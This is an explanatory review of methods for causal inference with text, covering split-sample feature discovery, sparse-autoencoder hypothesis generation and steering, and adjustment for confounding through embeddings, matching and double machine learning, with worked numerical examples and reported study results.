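Every comment is unique, so a researcher who knows the effect of one learns little about the effect of another. The researcher needs a rule that reduces each text to a simple value, such as 1 for civil and 0 for uncivil. Egami, Fong and colleagues call this rule the codebook function, g, in *How to make causal inferences using texts* (2022). The treatment effect is the average difference in readers' responses between texts with g = 1 and texts with g = 0, if nothing else about them differs.

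The researcher has to fix g before anyone can estimate an effect, because g defines the treatment. "Civil" might mean containing no insults, thanking the council or keeping to the topic, and the effect may depend on the definition. Egami and colleagues hold that no single g is correct, but that a good one is interpretable, relevant to a theory, accurately labelled and practical to apply. They note in the 2018 preprint of *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* that these aims conflict. A broad label such as "civility" sounds more important, but a narrow one such as "contains no insults" may describe the measurement better and make the result easier to replicate.

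### Why discovery and testing need separate data

Researchers seldom know g before they see the texts. They read a sample, or run a topic model or a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and choose the features that look promising. If they then estimate effects on the same data, they may mistake noise for an effect. Suppose a researcher tests 100 features that have no effect on agreement, and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points. The largest of the 100 estimates will be about 5 points on average. With new readers, the estimate for that same feature would average zero.

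Egami and colleagues add that the definition of the outcome or treatment can depend on chance. In their example, the outcome is text: two of four people receive a treatment, and then all four write an answer. The first two people write about candidates' morals if treated and about taxes if not. The other two write about polarisation if treated and immigration if not. If the first two receive the treatment, the answers cover only morals and immigration. If the first and third receive it, all four topics appear. A researcher who builds categories from the answers would therefore measure different outcomes under different random assignments, and couldn't tell how much the estimate would vary across repeated experiments.

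They recommend splitting the sample:

1. Randomly divide the data into a training set and a test set before doing anything else. An even split is the default.
2. Look for features in the training set only, revising g as often as necessary.
3. Check the labels by reading training texts, then fix g, the labels and the plan for the analysis.
4. Apply g to the test set once and estimate the effects.
5. Check that the labels also fit the test texts, without changing anything.

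The rule leaves fewer texts for each stage, and following it can require collecting new data. Egami and colleagues asked people how the government should treat a man who had entered the United States illegally, and told some of them that he had served two earlier prison sentences. After opening the test set, they realised that some of their topic labels were wrong. Relabelling the topics then would have defeated the purpose of the split, so they ran the experiment again with 1,094 people. Those who were told of the man's record wrote more about deportation and maximum punishment.

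Splitting the data doesn't guarantee that another team will reach the same conclusion. Egami and colleagues also studied which features of complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau lead to a prompt response. Detailed complaints were more likely to get one in the 2018 preprint but less likely in the 2022 version, which used newly discovered features. The words that marked a complaint as "detailed" were similar both times, but the other features had changed. That change may explain the reversal, because the analysis estimated all the effects together, much as in Lipton's example of vaccination and flu. The people complaining also chose their own words, so differences between them may have distorted both results.

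### An experiment on candidate biographies

Fong and Grimmer (2016), in *Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora*, had already used a split sample in an experiment with real respondents. They took 1,246 Wikipedia biographies of US congressional candidates, removed the names, and had 1,886 people each rate up to four randomly chosen biographies from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The average rating was 62.3. They used half of the 5,303 ratings to discover features of the biographies and the other half to estimate how those features affected the ratings.

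Their statistical model searches for yes/no features that help explain both the words in a biography and its rating. They avoided using the share of a biography devoted to each topic because these shares must add up to one. A biography with a larger share about military service must have a smaller share about something else, and either change could have affected the rating.

The model found ten features. Five had an effect whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero:

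| Feature | Change in rating (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Military service, first feature | +3.21 | 1.34 to 5.12 |
| Military service, second feature | +4.00 | 1.53 to 6.45 |
| Advanced degree | +2.43 | 0.49 to 4.38 |
| Political experience | −2.26 | −4.26 to −0.24 |
| Legal experience | −2.34 | −4.28 to −0.29 |

With a Bonferroni correction for ten tests, only the two military effects would remain significant.

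Random assignment ensures that people who read military biographies do not differ systematically from the other readers, but the biographies may still differ in other ways. Candidates with military experience may also have different education or families, or longer biographies. According to Egami and colleagues, this isn't a problem if the unmeasured features are unrelated to the measured one or have no effect on the response. The second condition is easy to violate. Two biographies may both mention military service, but readers would probably respond differently if one added that the candidate "was dishonorably discharged".

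### Generating hypotheses with a sparse autoencoder

Fong and Grimmer's model described biographies with ten features, whereas an SAE can supply many more candidates. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, use one in three steps:

1. **Generate features.** They train an SAE on embeddings of the texts, each a list of 1,536 numbers. The outcome plays no part at this stage.
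2. **Select features.** A regression predicts the outcome from the latents. It includes a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero, which leaves a short list of latents.
3. **Describe them.** A language model describes each selected latent in a phrase, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked". This phrase is the hypothesis.

The phrase may predict the outcome less well than the latent does. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. Let S be the difference in average outcome between texts with and without a feature, for an outcome between 0 and 1. Then

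S(phrase) ≥ S(latent) − δ,

where δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the two shares of texts without the phrase's concept and without the latent).

Precision here is how often the latent is active when the text contains the concept, and recall is how often the text contains the concept when the latent is active. Suppose engagement is 0.30 higher for headlines where a latent is active, and precision and recall are both 90%. Suppose also that 95% of headlines lack the concept and the latent is inactive in 95%. Then δ is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105, so engagement must differ by at least 0.195 between headlines that fit the phrase and those that don't.

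Movva and colleagues tested the method on news headlines, congressional speeches and restaurant reviews. Of the 60 hypotheses it produced, 45 significantly predicted the outcome, while none of three alternative methods had more than 24 that did. On synthetic data with known answers, its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false findings, was at least 0.06 higher. The method was also more than ten times faster and cheaper than recent methods based on language models. An SAE computes all its latents for a text at once, whereas a language model has to check each proposed concept separately.

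Headlines that mentioned surprise got more engagement, and headlines with a question for the reader got less, but these are only correlations. Similarly, restaurant reviews that mention plans to return have higher ratings, but a good meal probably explains both.

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method by taking other variables into account when selecting latents, and *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) adds formal tests for many hypotheses at once. A causal claim about readers still requires an experiment or a way to adjust for confounders.

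### Steering a model to write the texts

Feldman and colleagues use SAEs both to find features and to write the texts for an experiment. They work with three collections of texts: comments at council meetings, labelled civil or uncivil; US political advertisements, labelled by party; and Reddit comments on news articles, labelled as discriminating against an out-group or supporting it.

**Selecting latents.** They start from existing SAEs for three open models and discard latents that concern formatting or are active on most of the texts. They standardise the remaining latents and compute the gap between the two labels,

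Δ = |E[Z | label 1] − E[Z | label 0]|,

where Z is the latent's value. They keep the latents with the largest gaps and train penalised regressions to predict the label from them. Latents that consistently receive large weights rank highest. A person then reads their descriptions on Neuronpedia and picks the ones worth testing.

**Steering.** The model writes a reply to each text, for example as another member of the council. While it writes, they change each activation a to

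a′ = a + α‖a‖d,

where d is the latent's decoder direction, ‖a‖ is the length of the activation and α is the strength. For the toy activation (2, 1), the length is about 2.24. If d is (0.6, 0.8) and α is 0.5, steering adds (0.67, 0.89) and gives (2.67, 1.89).

In one comment, a speaker asked the council to ban leaf blowers. With the steering strength α at 0, the reply from Alibaba's Qwen model supported the ban. When Feldman and colleagues raised α to 0.2 on a latent for insults, the reply was polite but opposed the ban. At 0.5, it mocked the speaker's "leaf blower fiasco". Steering therefore changed the reply's position before it added any insults. If people agreed less with the insulting reply, the reason might be its opposition to the ban rather than its insults.

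**Scoring intensity and coherence.** The intensity of a text is the average cosine similarity between its activations and the latent's direction. Feldman and colleagues fit a straight line to the average intensity at each steering strength and compute

I* = |slope| × range / average distance from the line.

The range is the difference between the highest and lowest average intensity. The score I* is high if intensity rises steadily with α, and low if it stays flat or jumps. For example, I* is 1.2 for a slope of 0.1, a range of 0.12 and an average distance of 0.01. Another language model rates the coherence of each text from 0 to 3, and J* is the average rating. The combined score is IC = I* × J*, so a J* of 2.5 would give 3.0 here.

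| Model | Layer | Intensity (I*) | Coherence (J*) | Combined (IC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 (early) | 0.44 | 2.59 | 1.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 (middle) | 1.71 | 2.41 | 4.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 31 (late) | 0.92 | 2.51 | 2.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 (early) | 0.81 | 2.33 | 1.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 (middle) | 1.47 | 2.29 | 3.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 (late) | 0.80 | 2.54 | 1.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 (early) | 0.37 | 2.51 | 0.94 |
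| Qwen2.5-7B | 15 (middle) | 1.71 | 2.25 | 3.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23 (late) | 1.45 | 2.43 | 3.27 |

Middle layers did best in every model because intensity responded most steadily there, although coherence was slightly lower than elsewhere.

The intensity score depends on the model's direction for insults, so a researcher would still have to check that people find the high-intensity texts more insulting. Once the researcher has chosen the feature, asking a model to add insults may work better than SAE steering, as prompting did in the comparison that Peng and colleagues summarise. Feldman and colleagues did not compare the two.

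### When the embedding reveals the treatment

To estimate an effect, Feldman and colleagues treat the fifth of texts with the highest intensity as treated (T = 1) and the fifth with the lowest as untreated (T = 0). Comparing the average responses to the two groups gives the right answer only if steering changed nothing else that affects the responses. Steering often changes other things too, so the researcher needs to hold the rest of the text fixed. An embedding records the text's topic, tone and position, which the researcher could then control for, but a good embedding also records the insults whose effect is being estimated.

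Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for how strongly a comment opposes the ban and one for whether it contains an insult. Opposition averages 0.8 among insulting comments and 0.2 among civil ones, with the same spread around each average. Readers' agreement starts at 60 points and falls by 5 for an insult and by 10 for each unit of opposition. The raw difference between the groups is −11 points, of which −6 comes from opposition. These are three of the comments:

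| Comment | Embedding (opposition, insult) | Agreement | Embedding minus the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, insulting | (0.6, 1) | 49 | (−0.2, 0) |
| B, civil | (0.6, 0) | 54 | (0.4, 0) |
| C, civil | (0.0, 0) | 60 | (−0.2, 0) |

A and B oppose the ban equally, so comparing them gives the true effect of an insult, −5. But a researcher who holds the whole embedding fixed can't compare them, because their second numbers differ. That number is 1 for every insulting comment and 0 for every civil one, so no insulting comment has a civil match. The embedding X therefore determines the treatment T, which means P(T = 1 | X) is always 0 or 1 and the overlap condition fails. A cruder embedding might leave some matches, but it might also fail to record opposition.

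### Taking the treatment out of the embedding

Feldman and colleagues propose two ways to remove the treatment from the embedding. The first predicts each number in the embedding from T and subtracts the prediction. Since T has only two values, this means subtracting each group's average, as in the last column of the table. The second drops the first principal component, the direction along which the embeddings vary most. When steering is effective, this direction carries much of the information about the treatment.

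Subtracting the averages restores overlap in the example, because A now matches C. But A's opposition to the ban is 0.6 stronger than C's, and comparing them gives −11, the same as the raw difference. The correction removed the difference in opposition along with the insult. Erasing an attribute that is correlated with the task can cause a similar problem, as He and colleagues found. Dropping a component would work better here if that component contained only the insult.

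Feldman and colleagues state three assumptions behind the correction. First, every text must have some chance of either treatment given its corrected embedding. Second, among texts with the same corrected embedding, the other features of treated and untreated texts must differ by at most δ. Third, the average response must change by at most L per unit change in those features. The error in the estimated effect is then at most 2Lδ. In the example, L is 10 and δ is 0.6, so the limit is 12 points, and the actual error is 6. If steering had changed average opposition by only 0.04, the error would have been 0.4.

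The test of the corrections used 607,500 generated texts. The outcomes came from a formula with a true average effect of 5, not from respondents' ratings. The table gives the average size of the error in the estimated effect, excluding latents with an IC score below 0.5.

| Texts | Full embedding | Group averages subtracted | First component dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council meetings | 3.89 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
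| Political advertisements | 4.38 | 2.14 | 1.37 |
| Reddit comments | 3.99 | 1.17 | 1.20 |

The root mean squared error in estimating how the effect varies from text to text also fell, from 4.3–4.7 to 1.7–3.0. These results are good evidence against adjusting for the full embedding. But for latents with low IC scores, subtracting averages sometimes failed badly. On texts from Qwen, the average error was 379, compared with 1.8 for the full embedding and 0.8 after dropping the first component.

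The simulations are a weak test of whether the corrections handle confounding. Feldman and colleagues computed the outcomes from the corrected embedding, so anything the correction removed, such as the difference in opposition, could not affect the outcomes. They also compared their corrections only with the full embedding. A simple difference between the two groups' averages might have done well on these outcomes too.

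### Using the activations of the model that wrote the text

Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, address the same problem by using the responses to decide what to adjust for:

1. An open language model, Llama 3, writes candidate biographies with or without a military background. It can also repeat existing biographies word for word. Its random sampling is off, since random choices of words could add confounding.
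2. They save the model's activation at the last token, R, a list of 4,096 numbers. The model produced the text from its own activations, so they don't need a separate embedding model.
3. Each respondent rates a randomly chosen text.
4. A small neural network compresses R into a shorter list, f(R), and predicts the ratings from it, with separate formulas for texts with and without the feature. Training minimises the average of [Y − μ_T(f(R))]², where Y is the rating and μ_T is the formula for that group.
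5. A second model estimates from f(R) the chance that a text has the feature. Double machine learning, which the next section explains, then combines the two sets of predictions.

R reveals the treatment, as an embedding does, but f(R) need not. The separate formulas already account for the treatment, so f(R) only has to contain what predicts ratings within each group. In the leaf blower example, opposition helps predict agreement among the insulting comments and among the civil ones. The insult number is the same within each group, so it predicts nothing there. The network can therefore keep a value of 0.6 for both A and B, which makes the right comparison possible. Some earlier methods also trained f(R) to predict the treatment, which removes the overlap again.

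The network may not find such a list. f(R) can miss confounders if it is too short or reveal the treatment if it is too long. The method also assumes that the treatment and the confounders are separable, meaning that neither determines the other. Military medals would violate this assumption, because a biography can hardly mention a candidate's medals without implying military service. Imai and Nakamura suggest checking whether any estimated chances from step 5 are close to 0 or 1. A researcher can also test whether a person or a model can change only the feature in question.

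Another problem is that two people may disagree about whether the same comment is civil. Imai and Nakamura extend the method to features as readers perceive them. They use the text's actual feature as an instrument, a variable that shifts what people perceive without depending on their personal characteristics.

In simulations based on the candidate biographies, the method had less bias and smaller errors than earlier methods, including the one in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*. Its confidence intervals also contained the true effect about as often as they should. Imai and Nakamura then reanalysed the ratings from Fong and Grimmer's respondents and again found a significant effect of military experience. That result is useful evidence about voters but weaker evidence for the correction, because nobody knows the true effect in real data. Most of the evidence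 for both groups' corrections comes from simulated outcomes. According to *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026), Imai and Nakamura have since extended their approach to images and sequences of treatments.

Feldman and colleagues have yet to show their steered texts to people, so they can't tell whether civility changes how others respond to a comment. A simpler experiment could answer this for a modest number of comments. Editors would write a civil and an uncivil version of each one, much as crowdworkers edited the reviews in CEBaB. They would keep the comment's position and length the same, and the researcher would randomly assign each person one version to read. If independent readers confirm that the two versions differ only in civility, the researcher can compare the average responses without adjusting for an embedding.

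## Using text features to adjust for confounding

A causal study can depend on text even when the text is neither the treatment nor the outcome. Suppose a news site wants to know whether reading an article on a phone instead of a computer affects how much people share it. The site can't choose its readers' devices, so it has to work from its records. An article's topic may influence both the device and the sharing, which would make it a confounder. Even if the site never recorded topics, it may be able to infer them from the articles' text and adjust for them.

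Suppose there are 200 articles, half of them about sport. Being read on a phone raises an article's sharing score by 2 points, and being about sport raises it by 0.5. Sport articles have an 88% chance of being read on a phone, and other articles have a 50% chance.

| Articles | Read on a phone | Read on a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | 88, scoring 2.5 | 12, scoring 0.5 |
| Other | 50, scoring 2.0 | 50, scoring 0.0 |
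| All | 138, average 2.32 | 62, average 0.10 |

The raw comparison gives an effect of 2.22 instead of 2, because sport makes up 64% of the phone articles and 19% of the others. Within each topic the difference is exactly 2, so an analyst who can recover the topic from the text can remove the bias.

*Text and Causal Inference* (Keith, Jensen and O'Connor, 2020) reviews studies that use text to adjust for confounding. One study used tweets from more than 63,000 college students to estimate how drinking affects them, and adjusted for the words in each student's earlier tweets. The tweets had to be earlier because drinking may change what students write, and adjusting for a consequence of the treatment can distort the estimate.

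Some confounders are easy to measure. *Matching with Text Data* (2018) notes that a few keywords may be enough to capture a confounder, in which case the analyst can count them. The methods below are for analysts who don't know which aspects of the text matter.

### Keeping the confounder and the comparable cases

A more detailed description of the articles is more likely to include the confounder, but it leaves fewer comparable articles. Ten yes/no features allow 1,024 kinds of article, so most of the 200 articles would have no match. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that collecting more articles may not solve this. If every article has at least a 10% chance of each device, no classifier can predict the device correctly more than 90% of the time. If a classifier predicts it correctly for 97% of new articles, this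 condition must fail for some of them.

Overlap can also seem to fail when it holds for the true confounder. In *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, Zhang and Cai (2025) simulated a treatment that depended on one confounder, with good overlap, then replaced that confounder with many noisy stand-ins. The more stand-ins they used, the more often the estimated chance of treatment fell below 3% or rose above 97%. Such estimates are a problem for methods that weight each treated case by one divided by its estimated chance of treatment, because a case with a 2% chance gets a weight of 50.

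*The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) proposes hiding the words that define the treatment before learning the representation from the text. This is meant to keep overlap when the text contains the treatment, as the insulting comments did.

### Matching on topics

Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen (2020), in *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching*, wanted to know whether Chinese social media users who have a post censored are more likely to be censored again. They looked for the censors' mistakes, meaning pairs of very similar posts where the censors removed only one. Their method has four steps:

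1. Fit a topic model that also estimates how word use differs between treated and untreated texts.
2. Compute each text's topic shares.
3. Compute a score for how closely its words resemble those of treated texts, beyond what its topics explain.
4. Sort the shares and scores into bins, and compare only texts that fall into the same bin on every measure. By default, each topic has two bins, divided at a share of 0.1.

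Matching requires both the word score and the topics. Topics alone could match a post about a protest with one about a holiday parade, because both can be equally about a public march. The score alone might match a post about protests with one about pornography if both were equally likely to be censored, and a person reading that pair couldn't tell whether the method had worked.

Roberts and colleagues tested the method on 3,201 articles about international relations. They simulated the treatments and outcomes, setting the true effect to −0.2. The hidden confounder was whether an article used quantitative methods.

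| Adjustment | Average error | 95% intervals containing the true effect | Treated articles kept (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.113 | 0% | 620 |
| Topics only | −0.034 | 55% | 549 |
| Word score only | −0.032 | 46% | 496 |
| Both | −0.022 | 83% | 393 |

Using both measures removed about four-fifths of the bias but dropped more than a third of the treated articles. In the censorship study, the method matched 879 posts. Afterwards, 0.9% of the censored users' posts returned a "permission denied" message, compared with 0.4% for the matched users, but the censored users did not post less.

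Dropping unmatched texts changes which cases the estimate describes. The matched posts were more often about environmental protests and less often about human rights lawyers, so the result may not apply to users who write about those lawyers. Roberts and colleagues also warn against adjusting for text that affects only the treatment, because this can increase any bias left by an unrecorded confounder.

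### Predicting the treatment and the outcome

Instead of matching, an analyst can train one model to predict the outcome and another to predict the chance of treatment. Let z be a description of the text, g(t, z) the predicted outcome under treatment t, and m(z) the predicted chance of treatment. For each text with actual treatment t and outcome y, the analyst computes

g(1, z) − g(0, z) + t[y − g(1, z)]/m(z) − (1 − t)[y − g(0, z)]/(1 − m(z))

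and averages the results. The first two terms are the predicted effect, and the other two correct it using the outcome model's errors.

In the phone example, suppose the outcome model ignores the topic and predicts 2.32 for every phone article and 0.10 for every computer article. The first two terms then give 2.22. If the other model correctly estimates the chances as 88% and 50%, the corrections average −0.22, which brings the estimate to 2. If the outcome model is right instead, its errors are zero and the estimate is 2 even if the estimated chances are wrong. Statisticians call this method doubly robust because only one of the two models has to be right.

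Double machine learning uses this formula with flexible models. It splits the data into parts and makes predictions for each part using models trained on the other parts, so no model can fit the noise in the texts it is used on.

The analyst still has to choose z. In *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations*, Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025) used BERT embeddings of film reviews, with simulated treatments and outcomes. Double machine learning removed the bias with plain linear models, but not with the lasso, a regression that sets most of its weights to zero. The lasso works well when only a few of the numbers in z matter. But a network can compute the same outputs after its internal numbers are rotated, so a concept need not be confined to a few of them. For example, if one number records the topic and a rotation moves it to the direction (0.6, 0.8), a model needs two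 numbers to recover the topic.

In *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference*, Veitch, Sridhar and Blei (2019) trained text embeddings specifically to adjust for confounding. Their model, causal BERT, learns to predict missing words, the treatment and the outcome at the same time. They prove that if adjusting for the full text is enough to remove confounding, so is adjusting for any representation that keeps everything the text reveals about the treatment, or everything it reveals about the outcome. The representation can therefore discard most of the text.

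In one simulation on Reddit comments, the true effect was 1 and the raw comparison gave 1.24. Causal BERT gave 1.07 or 1.15, depending on the formula, while ordinary BERT embeddings gave about −15. But adjustment can also make an estimate worse. When confounding was weak and the outcomes were noisier, the raw comparison gave 0.99 and causal BERT gave 1.50 or 2.07. On real data, computer science papers with a buzzword such as "neural" in the title were 8 percentage points more likely to be accepted at a conference, but after adjustment the estimated effect was −2 or −3 points. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that a black-box embedding makes it hard to judge whether the assumptions behind such an estimate hold.

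Zhang and Cai use readable words instead. Their method gives high weights to a few words in each text and penalises any relationship between the treatment model's errors and the outcome model's errors. Under their assumptions about noise, the errors are unrelated if the words are sufficient to adjust for confounding. Related errors therefore show that the words are insufficient, but the words may be insufficient even when the errors are unrelated.

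They tested this on hospital notes, with treatments and outcomes simulated from keywords such as "sepsis" and "shock". The estimated chance of treatment was extreme for 11% of the notes, compared with 31% for causal BERT, and the average error of the doubly robust estimate was 0.26, compared with 0.35. The words with the highest weights included all five keywords that defined the confounding. Another method, DIVA, had extreme chances for only 1.5% of the notes but an average error of 0.47. Good overlap is therefore weak evidence by itself, since a representation that has lost the confounder may still have excellent overlap.

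### Selecting sparse autoencoder latents

Zhong, Keith and Field (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, tried to get both a rich representation and a small one from an SAE. Their procedure is:

1. **Train the SAE.** They compute an embedding of each text and train an SAE on the embeddings. The main experiments used 128 latents, 32 of which could be active on any one text.
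2. **Select latents.** On 70% of the texts, they use the lasso to predict the treatment from the latents. They start with no latents and gradually weaken the penalty so that more enter.
3. **Test the selection.** On the remaining 30%, they check whether the other latents help to predict the treatment. If they do, the procedure returns to step 2 and adds more.
4. **Estimate the effect.** They use the selected latents for matching or for double machine learning.

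Step 3 tests for conditional independence, meaning that the treatment is unrelated to the omitted latents given the selected ones. It compares a model that uses the selected latents with one that uses all 128. The test statistic is twice the difference in their log-likelihoods, which measure how well each model fits. If 40 latents are selected and 88 omitted, the statistic would exceed about 111 by chance only 5% of the time. The procedure would therefore go back to add latents if the statistic were 120, and stop if it were 100.

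Passing this test does not show that the selection contains every confounder, because the test compares only the SAE's own latents and can't detect a confounder the SAE missed. The procedure also keeps latents that predict the device but are unrelated to sharing, which reduces overlap and carries the risk that Roberts and colleagues describe. Zhong and colleagues leave selecting latents by outcome to future work.

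### What the simulations found

Zhong and colleagues used real texts with simulated treatments and outcomes, and ran each of four settings 100 times. The true effect was always 2. In two settings, the confounder was whether a newsgroup post was about computers or religion, with the same effects and probabilities as in the phone example. The third setting had three classes: computers, religion and everything else. The fourth used 62,007 European Union laws, each of which could have several of five subject labels. The table shows the results of matching.

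| Confounder | Method | Average error | Intervals containing the true effect | Treated texts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | No adjustment | 0.153 | 0% | all |
| | Topic model | 0.115 | 0% | 2.2% |
| | All latents | 0.036 | 91% | 0.3% |
| | Selected latents | 0.031 | 65% | 15.3% |
| Religion | No adjustment | 0.087 | 0% | all |
| | Topic model | 0.047 | 5% | 2.4% |
| | All latents | 0.006 | 92% | 0.4% |
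| | Selected latents | 0.039 | 70% | 81.6% |
| Three classes | No adjustment | 0.157 | 0% | all |
| | Topic model | 0.104 | 28% | 2.1% |
| | All latents | 0.021 | 95% | 0.3% |
| | Selected latents | 0.027 | 77% | 4.8% |
| Several labels per law | No adjustment | 0.286 | 0% | all |
| | Topic model | 0.034 | 59% | 20.9% |
| | All latents | 0.034 | 92% | 0.3% |
| | Selected latents | 0.031 | 91% | 0.4% |

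Matching on all the latents removed most of the bias in every setting, but it kept less than 1% of the treated texts. For the computer confounder, that left fewer than 50 posts from a collection of 18,331. So few texts can be enough in a simulation where the effect is the same for every text. In a real study the effect may vary, and the average over a few dozen unusual posts could be misleading.

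Selecting latents kept far more of the newsgroup posts, but fewer of the intervals contained the true effect. For computers, the average error was slightly smaller after selection, so the intervals probably missed the true effect more often because the larger sample made them narrower. For religion, selection made the estimates worse. The number of selected latents was also unstable, ranging from 22 to 109 across ten of the runs with three classes.

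Selection barely increased the share of laws kept. The topic model kept a fifth of the treated laws. Its average error was about the same as that of the latents, and its estimates varied less from run to run, but its intervals contained the true effect much less often.

Part of the SAE's advantage on the newsgroup posts came from how Zhong and colleagues set the bins. For the main results, they divided each measure at zero and at the median of its positive values. When they moved the second cut to the 80th percentile, the topic model's error fell from 0.115 to 0.041 for computers and from 0.104 to 0.026 for three classes, close to the errors with all latents (0.034 and 0.020). The topic model's intervals then contained the true effect in 81% and 98% of runs. A topic model gives nearly every text a small share of every topic, so the median may separate one negligible share from another. For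 the laws, the higher cut made the topic model worse, and only 7% of its intervals contained the true effect. Both rules differ from Roberts and colleagues' default, which is a cut at 0.1.

Double machine learning failed in a way that would be hard to notice on real data. With the SAE latents, its average errors were between 0.03 and 0.05 on the newsgroup posts and 0.13 on the laws, and its intervals were so narrow that none contained the true effect in any run. With the original embeddings, it did worse than no adjustment in all four settings. Its error for computers, for example, was 0.187. Schulte and colleagues had removed the bias using embeddings and linear models, so the method seems sensitive to the data and to model details. Zhong and colleagues suggest that more careful tuning might help. On the laws, the outcome model did not converge, and some combinations of labels had too few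 treated or untreated laws to compare.

### Reading the features and the matches

Keith and colleagues caution against adjusting for all the available text without human validation, because nobody can diagnose the errors. Readable features let people see some of these errors. For example, if the news site's editors know that phone readers prefer sport, but no selected latent concerns sport, they have a reason to reject the analysis before looking at the estimated effect.

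Zhong and colleagues had a language model label the latents that their procedure selected most often. For the religion confounder, the procedure selected a latent for Bible citations in all 100 runs and one for discussions of morality in 47. Some of the religious posts came from an atheism newsgroup, where many posts may not cite scripture. The Bible latent would miss these posts, which may be why selection increased the error for religion. An analyst who saw the two labels could suspect this gap and check for it by reading posts that activated neither latent.

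A list of labels can also be hard to interpret. For the computer confounder, the procedure often selected latents for yeast infections, baseball and Bible citations. These are probably useful because a post about baseball is unlikely to be about computers, but an analyst who didn't know the confounder might conclude that baseball was a confounder. As in an audit, analysts need to check each label on new text.

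The number of selected latents provides another check on whether the SAE is large enough. When Zhong and colleagues trained an SAE with only 32 latents, the procedure selected nearly all of them in the three-class and multi-label settings, which suggests the SAE was too small to represent the confounders separately. However, selecting only some of the latents does not show that the SAE is large enough.

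Reading the matched texts can reveal problems that the features miss. In one of Roberts and colleagues' pairs, both posts are about protests in the city of Shifang. The censored post describes residents refusing to serve the police, and the uncensored one reports that the government has stopped the industrial project that prompted the protests. A reader may doubt that the censors left the second post up by mistake. If they left it up deliberately, the two posts are not comparable, even though they match on topics and word score.

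None of these checks can rule out an unrecorded confounder. Younger readers may use phones more and share more, whatever the topic, and the reader's age would not be in the articles. If age influenced both as strongly as sport does, a perfect adjustment for topic could still leave a bias about as large as the one it removed. Roberts and colleagues therefore also matched users on how often they had posted and been censored before, which isn't in the text of a single post.

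The best way to find out whether a text contains enough information to adjust for confounding is to compare the adjusted estimate with the result of a randomised experiment. Keith and colleagues describe a study that randomly assigned some participants to mathematics or vocabulary training and let others choose, then tested whether adjusting for a survey made the second group's results agree with the first's. They propose also asking participants to write about their education, so that researchers can test adjustment for text in the same way. The news site could run a small version of this test by paying volunteers to read articles on a randomly assigned device and letting a second group choose their own.
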